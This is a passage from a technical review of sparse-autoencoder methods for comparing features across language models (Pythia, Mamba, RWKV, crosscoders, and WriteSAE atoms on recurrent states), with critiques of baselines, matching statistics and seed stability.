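Whether that reading is right depends on how the second Pythia model differs from the first. For the small models, Wang and colleagues state that the random seed is different. For the large ones, they compared Pythia-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B-v0, which comes from a preliminary release of the Pythia models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, list what changed when they trained the whole set again:

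| Change from the preliminary release | Effect on the 2.8B model |
|---|---|
| Batches of 2 million tokens for every model | None, because it already used this size |
| Learning rate falls to 10% of its maximum in every model | None, because it already did so |
| Flash Attention, a faster way to compute attention | Slightly different rounding |
| More saved checkpoints early in training | None on the final weights |

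The list doesn't include a new random seed or a new order of the training data. According to its model card, *Pythia-2.8B* by Pythia's developer EleutherAI, the preliminary model had the same batch size and learning rate as the final version. So both 2.8B models may have started from the same weights and been trained on the same text in the same order.

Small rounding differences can grow over 143,000 training steps, so the two models may not be identical. The average of 0.847 between them shows that the models, or at least their dictionaries, differ. But they could well be more alike than two models trained with different seeds. That would make the retraining gap too small and the architecture gap too large by the same amount, which could be enough to change which gap is larger.

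The sum of the two gaps avoids this problem, because it depends only on Mamba and on the two sets of SAEs for one Pythia model. The sum is 0.125 for the small models and 0.086 for the large ones. On this measure, the larger Mamba and Pythia are more similar than the smaller ones, relative to the limit set by SAE training.

Models that would support a seed comparison now exist at some sizes. Biderman and colleagues originally trained only one copy of each Pythia model because a rigorous study of seeds would have been too expensive, at an estimated $10 million for 25 seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) later added 45 training runs, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The ten models at each size form 45 pairs, enough to measure how much the average varies from one pair of Pythia models to another. The feature-comparison study has only one such pair at each scale, so we don't know whether a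 gap of 0.044 is large compared with that variation.

### Both directions, and RWKV

MPPC has a direction. Searching Mamba for the best match to each Pythia feature answers a different question from searching Pythia for the best match to each Mamba feature. Wang and colleagues report both for every pair of models:

| Pair | Average for the first model's features | Average for the second model's features |
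|---|---|---|
| Pythia and a second Pythia model | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Pythia and RWKV | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Mamba and RWKV | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Mamba's features match Pythia's with a score of 0.74, which is higher than the score between two Pythia models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having a larger share of simple features, which tend to match well in any model. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that Mamba is more similar to Pythia than a second Pythia model is.

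For example, suppose simple features always match with a correlation of 1 and abstract ones with 0.5. A model with one simple feature and three abstract ones would average 0.625, while a model with three simple features and one abstract one would average 0.875. The averages differ only because the models have different proportions of simple and abstract features.

A fair comparison therefore has to start from the same set of features each time. When it starts from Pythia's features, the averages are 0.725 for the second Pythia model, 0.681 for Mamba and 0.61 for RWKV. RWKV's average is about 0.115 below the second Pythia model's, more than twice the gap for Mamba.

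The study doesn't include a second training run of Mamba or RWKV, so there is no similar reference for their features. RWKV's averages are only 0.49 with Pythia and 0.55 with Mamba, so many features in its dictionaries have no close match in either model.

A second set of SAEs on the same RWKV model would help show whether poor SAE training causes these low scores. If the two sets matched each other no better than they match Pythia, the SAEs would be the likely cause. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues say they are not claiming that Mamba is closer to transformers than RWKV is.

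### Matching features appear at similar depths

The best match for a feature in Pythia's layer l is most often near Mamba's layer 2l, which is the same relative depth because Mamba has twice as many layers. The search covered all layers, so it didn't force matches to appear at a particular depth.

Pythia's last layer is an exception, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute to its unusual residual stream and weaker SAE.

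The search in the other direction shows a slight departure from a two-to-one ratio of layers. Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two, and its first seven match Pythia's first three, which is one more Mamba layer in each case than that ratio would give. Mamba seems to use a larger part of its depth for simple features, which fits the explanation for its high average of 0.74.

Wang and colleagues take the alignment as support for the broader conjecture that language models are stretched or scaled versions of a common structure. The evidence is still narrow, because both models were trained on the same corpus and have residual streams of the same width. The position of a single match is also imprecise, because a feature that persists through several layers can match at any of them.

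### Simple features match best

When Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand, they found that those with a correlation close to 1 were mostly features for individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a prefix. More abstract features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. They give four examples, with descriptions that GPT-4o wrote for each side separately:

| Pythia feature | Mamba feature | Correlation |
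|---|---|---|
| Layer 6: the phrase "more or less" | Layer 12: the phrase "more or less" | 0.830 |
| Layer 1: "in" before a location | Layer 1: "in" before a time or location | 0.682 |
| Layer 7: kinds of intellectual works, or parts of them | Layer 19: long words related to books, videos and events | 0.355 |
| Layer 10: being, or a state of being | Layer 19: "was" and the pronoun or verb before it | 0.295 |

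Abstract features may score lower because their activation strengths can differ more. Two features for intellectual works might both be active on "treatise" and "hymn", but one more strongly on the first word and the other on the second. Feature A in the six-token example scored only 0.71 for this reason. A moderate score can therefore come from two features with the same theme or from two that only partly overlap.

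To test the pattern on more features, they gave GPT-4o the ten passages on which each feature was most active, with 17 tokens per passage and an activation for each token. GPT-4o rated the feature's complexity on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Meaning | Example from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single token | An opening bracket |
| 2 | One word in several spellings or languages | Mentions of dogs |
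| 3 | A phrase, category or sentence structure | Website addresses |
| 4 | High-level meaning or structure | Return statements in code |
| 5 | One theme across diverse contexts | Feelings of togetherness |

Very few features got a 5, so the results cover ratings 1 to 4. Simpler Pythia features had higher scores in both Mamba and the second Pythia model. The trend was weaker between two sets of SAEs on the same model, where features rated 1 had a lower average score than features rated 2.

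Complexity lowers the scores in both Mamba and the second Pythia model, so Wang and colleagues argue that subtracting one score from the other cancels its effect. This justifies the feature-by-feature differences described above at least roughly, but the effect cancels exactly only if complexity lowers both scores equally. If the scores of abstract features drop more in Mamba than in a second transformer, part of that drop remains in the difference.

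GPT-4o also rated how consistent each feature's ten passages were. Features with no clear pattern mostly had an MPPC below about 0.2, and those with a pattern were mostly above it. In a manual check, most features below 0.2 were active on unrelated text. The threshold is close to the 0.196 bound for random dictionaries, so their best matches in Mamba are little better than a typical feature would get by chance. These features may be noise from training the SAE or the language model.

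GPT-4o's ratings are a rough measure of feature complexity and consistency. Wang and colleagues had human experts rate 64 features for complexity and 32 for consistency. GPT-4o's ratings explained only 29% of the variance in the human complexity ratings and 17% in the consistency ratings. The consistency results also use only two levels, although the prompt specified five.

The Pythia and Mamba features in the "state of being" pair appear again, under the same numbers, among the examples of uninterpretable pairs, but with different passages and a correlation of 0.159. At least one of the two entries must be mislabelled.

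The link with complexity makes it hard to find features that only one architecture has. An abstract feature with a loose match and a feature with no counterpart can both have a low MPPC, and Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to Pythia or Mamba. They warn that a crosscoder, which learns one shared dictionary for two models, may similarly list a concept as two features, one for each model, when the models merely respond most strongly to different examples of it.

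## How much does a matched feature prove?

In the studies described so far, two features match if they are active on the same tokens. A match is evidence that both models respond to the same thing in the text, but it doesn't show that they represent it in the same way or use it for the same purpose. A match also means little if unrelated features would score just as high. This last problem is most serious for Nagaraj and colleagues' result that 99.98% of their Mamba features align with a Pythia feature.

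### The 99.98% result

Nagaraj and colleagues ran Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia and recorded the tokens on which each feature's activation was above zero. For each of the 12,288 Mamba features, they searched the 32,768 Pythia features for the one with the highest Jaccard score J (tokens that activate both features, divided by tokens that activate at least one). The best scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. They then sorted the Mamba features into categories:

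| Category | Best Jaccard score | Mamba features |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Above 0.35 | 12,285 |
| "Grey matter" | 0.28 to 0.35 | 2 |
| Buffer zone | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0 |
| "Alien" | Below 0.25 | 1 |

These scores are low for features called "aligned". Even in the best pair, both features are active on only 41% of the tokens where at least one is active. The thresholds come from the observed range of scores, and the paper acknowledges that they describe the data rather than set a standard for alignment.

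### What unrelated features would score

Suppose a Mamba feature is active on a share p of all tokens, an unrelated Pythia feature is active on a share q, and the two are independent. Both are active on a share pq of tokens, and at least one is active on p + q − pq. The expected score is therefore about:

J = pq / (p + q − pq)

| Mamba feature active on | Pythia feature active on | Expected score if unrelated |
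|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 1% of tokens | 0.005 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.01 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 40% | 90% | 0.38 |
| 40% | 100% | 0.40 |

When a Mamba feature is paired with a Pythia feature that is always active, the score equals the Mamba feature's firing rate. The expected score for a pair of unrelated features rises with the Pythia feature's firing rate, so a Mamba feature's best match among unrelated Pythia features is the one that is active most often. A single very common Pythia feature could therefore be the best match for thousands of Mamba features.

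Chance alone could reproduce the reported range. Suppose the most common Pythia feature is active on 90% of tokens, and nearly all Mamba features are each active on 37% to 43%. If the models were unrelated, the best scores would then lie between 0.355 and 0.410. The one "alien" feature, with a score of 0.234, would just be rarer, active on about 24% of tokens.

Whether this happened depends on the firing rates, which the paper doesn't report. Rates near 40% would be far too high for a useful SAE, but they are possible if the sparsity penalty was too weak. Counting every activation above zero also makes high rates more likely, since a feature can respond strongly to one word and still be very weakly active on much of the text.

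The lack of high scores is another warning sign. Wang and colleagues found many near-perfect matches between Mamba-130m and Pythia-160M, mostly for single tokens such as punctuation marks, but none of the 12,288 features here scores above 0.411.

Nagaraj and colleagues say that future work should establish a baseline by sampling random pairs of features, but that baseline would be too low because each reported score is the best of 32,768 candidates. It would be better to shift Pythia's activation records by several thousand tokens and repeat the whole search. The shift would preserve every firing rate and the number of candidates but break any real connection between the features.

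The unequal dictionaries give each Mamba feature more candidate matches. The paper acknowledges that the smaller Mamba dictionary may also force unrelated content into one feature. This matters for the paper's main example of a difference between the models. A Mamba feature with a score of 0.324 is active on slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capitalised Spanish text, while its Pythia match seems to be active only on line breaks after times in tables.

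Based on a single pair of features, Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's limited state makes it combine unrelated formatting in one feature. The score is hard to reconcile with their description. If the Pythia feature were active only on those line breaks, at least 32% of the tokens that activate the Mamba feature would also have to be such line breaks, but none of the three Mamba examples they show is one. Weak activations spread over much of the text would explain the overlap more easily.

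Without firing rates or a baseline, the 99.98% is almost no evidence about whether the two models share features. Wang and colleagues' correlations avoid this problem because subtracting each feature's mean gives unrelated features an expected correlation of zero, however often they are active. The remaining problems affect both measures.

### Matches that depend only on the current token

Both models receive the same token at the same position. Features that depend only on that token will therefore match, however differently the models process the rest of the text.

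Two features can also correlate highly when only one of them uses context. Suppose a Pythia feature is active on every occurrence of the word "bank", and a Mamba feature is active only on the 80% of those occurrences where the word means a financial institution. If both have constant strength when active, their correlation is 0.89, even though only the Mamba feature distinguishes between meanings.

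One way to measure this effect is to train SAEs on a model with random weights. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised all of Pythia-70m except its token embeddings and compared the resulting features with those of the trained model. After filtering, only about 1% of the feature pairs remained, and these had very low geometric similarity. The matches they found between trained models therefore seem to reflect something learned in training.

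However, the filters remove features for punctuation, spaces and line breaks, which are the matches a random model is most likely to share. The result therefore doesn't show how much such features contribute to an unfiltered average like the one for Mamba and Pythia. Wang and colleagues' baseline used random dictionaries rather than a random language model, so it doesn't show this either. An SAE trained on a Mamba with random weights but trained embeddings would give a better reference level. Another option is to subtract each feature's average activation for the current token before computing the correlations, to leave only the effect of context.

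### Several features with the same match

A search for the best match can pair any number of features with the same partner. For example, suppose Pythia has one feature for all months and Mamba has twelve, one for each month. All twelve Mamba features would have the same best match, each with a correlation of about 0.29 if the months are equally common. Those low correlations would make it easy to miss that both models represent months, while counting the matches would make it look as if Pythia had twelve month features.

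A one-to-one matching prevents several features from sharing a partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025) used it in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* to compare SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds. They found that most features had the same partner as in a simple search for each feature's best match.

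That is reassuring for seed comparisons, where both dictionaries have the same size and describe the same activations. It may not hold for Nagaraj and colleagues, whose dictionaries differ in size and whose measure favours common features. They don't report how many different Pythia features appear among the 12,288 best matches. If the number is very small, the matches are probably due to chance.

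Lan and colleagues removed pairs in which several features shared a partner, pairs active mainly on punctuation, and pairs with no top tokens in common. In most of their comparisons, only 10% to 30% of the pairs remained.

### Features that an SAE happens to miss

A feature without a match may still exist in the other model, because a single SAE finds only some of the features that could describe a model's activations. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of a feed-forward sublayer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the initial weights. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's features still appeared in none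 of the others.

On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30% of their features. Larger dictionaries generally had less overlap, and longer training increased it.

Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a judge model using that description identified its passages with a score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that Pythia had no such feature. The same mistake is possible with Mamba, so an unmatched Pythia feature is weak evidence of a difference between the architectures.

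The type of SAE also affects how closely features match. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. This fits Wang and colleagues' results on Pythia, where two sets of SAEs on one model also matched less closely with TopK.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. It counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but only to about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

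They also compared types of SAE at a similar number of active features:

| Type of SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The L1 dictionary is much more reproducible but reconstructs activations less accurately. A researcher who wants to compare models feature by feature might reasonably accept that loss.

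Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features, and sets of unstable features four times as large to allow for their lower firing rates. Removing the unstable features had little effect, and did far less damage to reconstruction and predictions than removing the stable ones. The unstable features were also more often active on superficial patterns such as word fragments. Much of what a single SAE misses may therefore matter little to the model.

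Some of the instability also arises because SAEs divide the same region differently. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets cover the same space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none counts as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues found a pattern like this in GPT-2. The unstable features seldom reappeared individually, but the main directions of the region they covered in one SAE also described the regions covered by unstable features in the others well.

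These results concern pairs of SAEs on the same model. They support using a seed comparison, as Wang and colleagues did, instead of expecting perfect matches. They also mean that listing individual "Mamba-only" features requires several SAEs per model. A feature that appears in each of ten Mamba SAEs and has no counterpart in ten Pythia SAEs would be much better evidence than an unmatched feature from a single pair.

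The reappearance rate is also a useful check on automated descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 could still score highly for interpretability, but few of their features reappeared from one SAE to the next.

### Whether matched features have the same geometry

Co-activation doesn't involve the features' directions. Nagaraj and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Mamba and Pythia have "virtually identical latent geometries". Testing that claim requires comparing the atoms.

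The atoms of two models can't be compared directly, because each model has its own coordinate system, and the residual streams may differ in width. Lan and colleagues compared how the atoms are arranged relative to one another. They paired features by activation correlation, applied the filters described above, and used two measures:

- **SVCCA** (singular value canonical correlation analysis) keeps the main directions of variation in each set of atoms, finds the linear combinations that correlate best across the pairs, and averages those correlations.
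- **RSA** (representational similarity analysis) computes the distance between every two atoms within each model, then tests whether the distances have a similar ranking in both models.

For example, suppose the atoms for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are close together in both models and the atom for "anger" is far from both. RSA would give a high score even if all three atoms pointed in completely different directions in the second model than in the first.

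The researchers then shuffled the pairs to find out what scores unrelated features would get. Some of the SVCCA results were:

| Models compared | Features included | Number of features | Matched pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | Emotions | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
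| Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B | Countries | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

All but the last result are statistically significant, so the arrangement of many matched features is far more similar than chance would produce, though the similarity is only partial. Between the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA only 0.195. Both are well above the random level, but the RSA score means the distances between features agree only weakly.

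Features with well-matched activations also didn't always have similar geometry. Lan and colleagues mention that a set of pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03. This is the most direct evidence that the correlations between Mamba and Pythia can't replace a geometric comparison.

All the models in this study are transformers, and the results apply only to the minority of pairs that passed the filters. Wang and colleagues' dictionaries would allow the same test on Mamba and Pythia, since it requires only a shared tokenizer, paired activations and the dictionary atoms.

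### Removing a feature and its match

Two features could be active on the same tokens and have different effects on the model. The way to find out is to intervene. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. The study paired features from SAEs with different seeds by decoder direction, removed one feature from a layer, and recorded the change in the model's output. It then removed the matched feature instead and compared the two changes:

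error = ‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For instance, a second change in the same direction but half the size barely passes.

Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed the test. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. A match is therefore evidence of a similar effect, but in some settings most matched pairs fail the test.

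Li also computed the error at the layer where the feature is removed, which is much cheaper because it doesn't require running the rest of the model:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two atoms, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If r = 1, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.90, the error is 0.29, so this pair would probably fail even though its directions and activations both look well matched. On the first set of test images, this rule correctly predicted at least 98.7% of the outcomes in each setting.

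The formula doesn't apply to a Mamba feature and a Pythia feature, because the cosine between atoms in different coordinate systems is meaningless. But Mamba-130m and Pythia-160M have the same vocabulary, so their predictions are comparable. A researcher could remove a feature from Pythia, record how the probability of each next token changes, and do the same with the matched feature in Mamba. The comparison should include predictions at later tokens, which removing the Mamba feature would affect partly through the recurrent states. Shuffling the matches would show how much agreement to expect by chance, and a second Pythia model would show how well matched features agree when the architecture is the same.

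Until someone runs this test, the best evidence on functional similarity between language models comes from transformers. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four models of about 1 billion parameters from different families. They scored descriptions of its features separately in each model and correlated the scores across pairs of models. Three scores for how well a description fits the feature's activations had average correlations of about 0.92, but a score for whether the feature affects the model's output as described had a correlation of only 0.37. They conclude that the models use shared features in only partly similar ways and that their results don't establish causal equivalence.

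### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* avoids matching two separate dictionaries by learning a single one for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For activations x_A and x_B of two models on the same text, it computes:

f = ReLU(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + b)

x̂_A = D_A f + b_A

x̂_B = D_B f + b_B

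The two models share one set of feature activations f, but each feature has two atoms, a column of D_A for the first model and a column of D_B for the second. Training minimises the sum of both reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's activation by the combined length of its two atoms. A feature is shared if both atoms have substantial length, but if the length of one has shrunk to almost zero, the feature appears to be specific to the other model.

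Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. Of 1 million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 appeared specific to each model. Most shared features had atoms with similar directions in the two models, but a few thousand had atoms with unrelated or opposed directions. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, so a shared feature may still have a different role in each model.

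### Features that only seem to be model-specific

An L1 penalty can make a shared concept look specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes the atom for the model in which the concept is weaker. Suppose λ = 0.2, a feature has an activation of 1, and its concept has a strength of 3 in Pythia but 0.08 in Mamba. Keeping a Mamba atom of length 0.08 would reduce the squared error by 0.0064 but add 0.016 to the penalty. Training therefore shrinks the atom to zero, and the concept appears specific to Pythia.

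In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder uses different features for the same concept in each model. Suppose the concept has a strength of 3 in one model and 2 in the other. The penalty is λ × 5 whether one shared feature represents both or two separate features do, so sharing does not lower the loss. A limit on the number of active features would favour the shared feature, because it counts as one active feature instead of two.

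Minder and colleagues looked for these errors in crosscoders trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder classified 3,176 features as specific to the chat model. For each one, the researchers found the multiple of its contribution in the chat model that best fitted the base model's activations. This multiple should be close to zero if the feature is absent from the base model. Many of the 3,176 features failed this check. The chat-specific features showed almost no sign of either error in a crosscoder that kept only the strongest activations in each batch.

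The check works for a base model and its fine-tuned version because the two have similar coordinates. For Mamba and Pythia, a researcher would first have to fit a new direction in the second model. The one-token delay from Mamba's convolution could also make a crosscoder represent one shared feature as two.

Limited dictionary size creates a bias in the other direction. Training favors shared features because they reduce the error in both models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues write in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that an exclusive feature must reduce its one model's error by more to be learned. In their experiments, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were polysemantic, responding to unrelated things. A polysemantic feature found only in Mamba could therefore be a product of the crosscoder rather than of Mamba's limited memory.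 Designating some features as shared, with a weaker penalty, made the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

### Dedicated features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary of their *dedicated feature crosscoder* into three groups: features that can reconstruct only the first model's activations, features that can reconstruct only the second's, and a large shared group. An exclusive feature therefore doesn't have to be useful for both models to be learned.

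The "cross-architecture" crosscoder study compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. All four are transformers, so "cross-architecture" here refers to differences between model families, not between attention and recurrence. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses a crosscoder to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense ones. No published crosscoder appears to compare a transformer with a purely recurrent model.

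The method found features related to differences in behaviour. One Qwen feature controlled how closely answers about Chinese politics followed the government's position, and one GPT-OSS feature controlled refusals on copyright grounds. To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from that model's activations to the other's and used it to transfer the feature's direction. They then steered both models and had a judge model compare the results. These two features got the highest exclusivity score, meaning the transferred direction did not reproduce the behaviour.

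However, most features in the exclusive groups did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. In tests on artificial data with known answers, the dedicated version found more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives too. Results also varied between training runs, with the broad feature for Chinese politics appearing with all three seeds and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism with only two.

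The share of exclusive features is also chosen before training (5% in the main runs), so a dedicated feature crosscoder would fill its exclusive groups even if it compared a model with itself. It could find candidates for real differences between Mamba and Pythia, but the size of the groups would not measure how different the models are. Running the same crosscoder on two Pythia models trained with different seeds would help show how many convincing exclusive features appear without any change in architecture.

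Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that "exclusive" refers only to how a model represents information. Llama can contain information about the Chinese government's positions without having a single direction that controls their expression, as Qwen does.

### A shared dictionary applied to a hybrid

The closest thing to a crosscoder on a recurrent model is an extension of Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary to the hybrid Qwen3.5-2B. They trained the dictionary on four transformers, froze it, and then trained only a new encoder and decoder for the hybrid. The features kept their existing descriptions.

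The hybrid's reconstruction explained 97% as much variance as an SAE trained for the hybrid alone. When the hybrid's encoder chose the active features without using the other models, the activations had a median correlation of 0.784 with those of the four transformers, compared with 0.785 among the transformers.

These numbers show that a dictionary learned from transformers can describe a hybrid's residual stream almost as well as a dedicated one. They don't show that an SAE trained only on the hybrid would learn the same features, because part of the training fitted the hybrid's encoder to features learned from the transformers. In the comparison of the four transformers, correlations were 1.8 times as high for the shared dictionary as for dictionaries trained separately and matched afterwards. A hybrid's residual stream also contains the output of its attention layers, so the result may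 not extend to a model without attention.

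## Can a dictionary describe what is written into the recurrent state?

So far a dictionary can describe what is written into the recurrent state only in a limited sense, and mainly in one small hybrid model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The evidence comes from WriteSAE, an SAE with matrix-shaped atoms that Young introduced in May 2026. When one of its atoms replaces what a token writes to the state, the model's predictions usually stay closer to the original than when the write is removed. This is a lenient test, and an ordinary SAE does equally well on it in the same model. On a larger model from the same family, WriteSAE's atoms do no better than chance.

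### Atoms in the shape of a write

Each token writes to the state of a Gated DeltaNet head by adding a rank-1 matrix, β k vᵀ. In Qwen3.5-0.8B this matrix is 128 × 128. A WriteSAE atom has the same form, u wᵀ, with u in place of the key and w in place of the value, so it can replace a single write directly. It has 256 parameters (128 + 128), compared with 16,384 for a dense atom.

Only the decoder has fewer parameters. WriteSAE's standard encoder has a weight for every entry of the state for each feature, so an SAE with 2,048 features has about 34 million parameters, half as many as a flat SAE. Young also tested a *bilinear* encoder, which computes each feature's activation by multiplying the state by one learned vector on the left and another on the right. An SAE with this encoder has about 1 million parameters.

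Young trained a separate SAE for each head in layers 1, 9 and 17, using the states from 5,000 web passages. The SAE keeps the 32 largest activations at each token and minimises

‖(S_t − M) − Σ a_i u_i w_iᵀ‖²

plus a term that revives inactive atoms. Here M is the head's average state and a_i is the activation of atom i. Subtracting M means that the atoms describe how a state differs from the average. No part of this loss refers to the write at token t.

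### Reconstruction, dead features and seeds

Restricting atoms to rank 1 costs little accuracy in layers 1 and 9 but a lot in layer 17. The table gives the squared error on held-out text, averaged over 16 heads and three seeds, in units of 0.00001:

| Type of SAE | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.61 | 2.58 | 30.1 |
| Rank-1 atoms, dense encoder | 2.83 | 2.69 | 52.8 |
| Rank-1 atoms, bilinear encoder | 4.07 | 3.09 | 54.0 |

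A likely reason is that the states in layer 17 are less dominated by a single rank-1 pattern. Young reports that the largest singular value is about 12 times the second largest in layer 1, but only 3 times in layer 17.

The gap in dead features mentioned earlier, 32% in bilinear SAEs against 80% in flat ones, comes from a sweep of 720 training runs with the bilinear encoder. The gap depends on how long the SAEs train. In a separate check with a small training budget, the bilinear SAE had more dead features than the flat one, 93% against 87%. With ten times as many states and ten times as many passes over them, it had fewer, 86% against 93%.

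The dictionary behind most of the detailed results, for head 4 of layer 9, has the same problem. Only 316 of its 2,048 atoms were ever active on the validation text. If 32 atoms are active at every token, each of these 316 is active on about 10% of tokens on average, a high rate for a feature meant to be named. Replacing TopK with a learned threshold left only 16 dead atoms, but about 1,142 atoms were active at each token, so that dictionary was hardly sparse.

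Individual atoms are also unstable. Fewer than 1% had a match with cosine similarity above 0.9 in a dictionary trained from another seed. The overall success rates can still be meaningful, but a particular atom reflects the dictionary's training run more than the model.

Young describes a few atoms from one of these runs. One is active at delimiters next to list numbers, another on fragments of recently introduced names, and a third where a factual statement continues. These are selected examples, and the paper has no interpretability scores for the whole dictionary.

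For another atom, Young picked the token whose probability fell most when the write was deleted, then measured how erasing the atom's contribution changed that token's log probability. It fell by a median of 0.116 nats, but the token's median rank was already about 68,000, so the change would hardly ever affect the generated text. Picking the token by a similar deletion also makes a drop more likely, unless the token was picked and the effect measured at different positions.

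### Replacing a write with an atom

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an atom can do the work of a write, so Young tested this directly:

1. At a token where the SAE is active, find the atom with the largest activation a.
2. Subtract the model's write, β k vᵀ, from the state and add a u wᵀ instead.
3. Finish the forward pass and measure the KL divergence between the changed predictions and the original ones.
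4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from a fresh copy of the state with nothing in place of the write, and again with a random atom that has the same activation.

The main test used head 4 in each of the three layers. The KL values are medians, in nats:

| Layer | Positions | Trained atom | Deletion | Random atom | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
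| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The trained atom was better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions, and at 89.5% the trained atom was best and the random atom was worst.

The layer 9 positions come from only eight atoms, most of which Young selected for their close alignment with the model's writes. A broader test on the same head covered 87 atoms, with an average success rate of 89.8%. Across the 15 heads of layer 9 that had active atoms, the rate ranged from 82.6% to 93.2%. The result therefore extends beyond the original eight atoms and the one head.

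The size of the improvement varies more across layers than the success rate does. In layer 9, the median KL with the atom is 37% of the median with deletion. In layers 1 and 17, it is 73% and 71%, so most of the disturbance remains. Young gives the ratio of the three conditions as 1 : 2.70 : 4.90 and says it holds in layers 1 and 17, but the values for layer 1 give 1 : 1.36 : 1.73.

The absolute values are also questionable. A median of 1.09 nats is very large for deleting one token's write in one of the model's 288 recurrent heads. Elsewhere, Young gives median KLs of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual well-aligned atoms, then a pooled median of 0.40. A pooled median can't lie outside the range of the medians that go into it, so these figures must come from different measurements or contain an error. In another test, deleting the writes wherever any well-aligned atom was active raised the loss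 by only 0.005 bits per token. The paper doesn't explain how these results fit together, so the comparisons within each row of the table are safer to use than the values themselves.

### Is deletion a demanding baseline?

Deletion is an easy baseline to beat, partly because of the delta rule. Young's deletion removes the new value but doesn't restore the old one. If a token replaces (4, 0) with (0, 2), as in the earlier example, deletion leaves (0, 0) under that key, which matches neither value.

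Almost any small matrix that slightly resembles the write would be closer to it than zero. Let the write have length 1, the atom length r, and the cosine between them be c. The squared distance between the two is

1 + r² − 2rc

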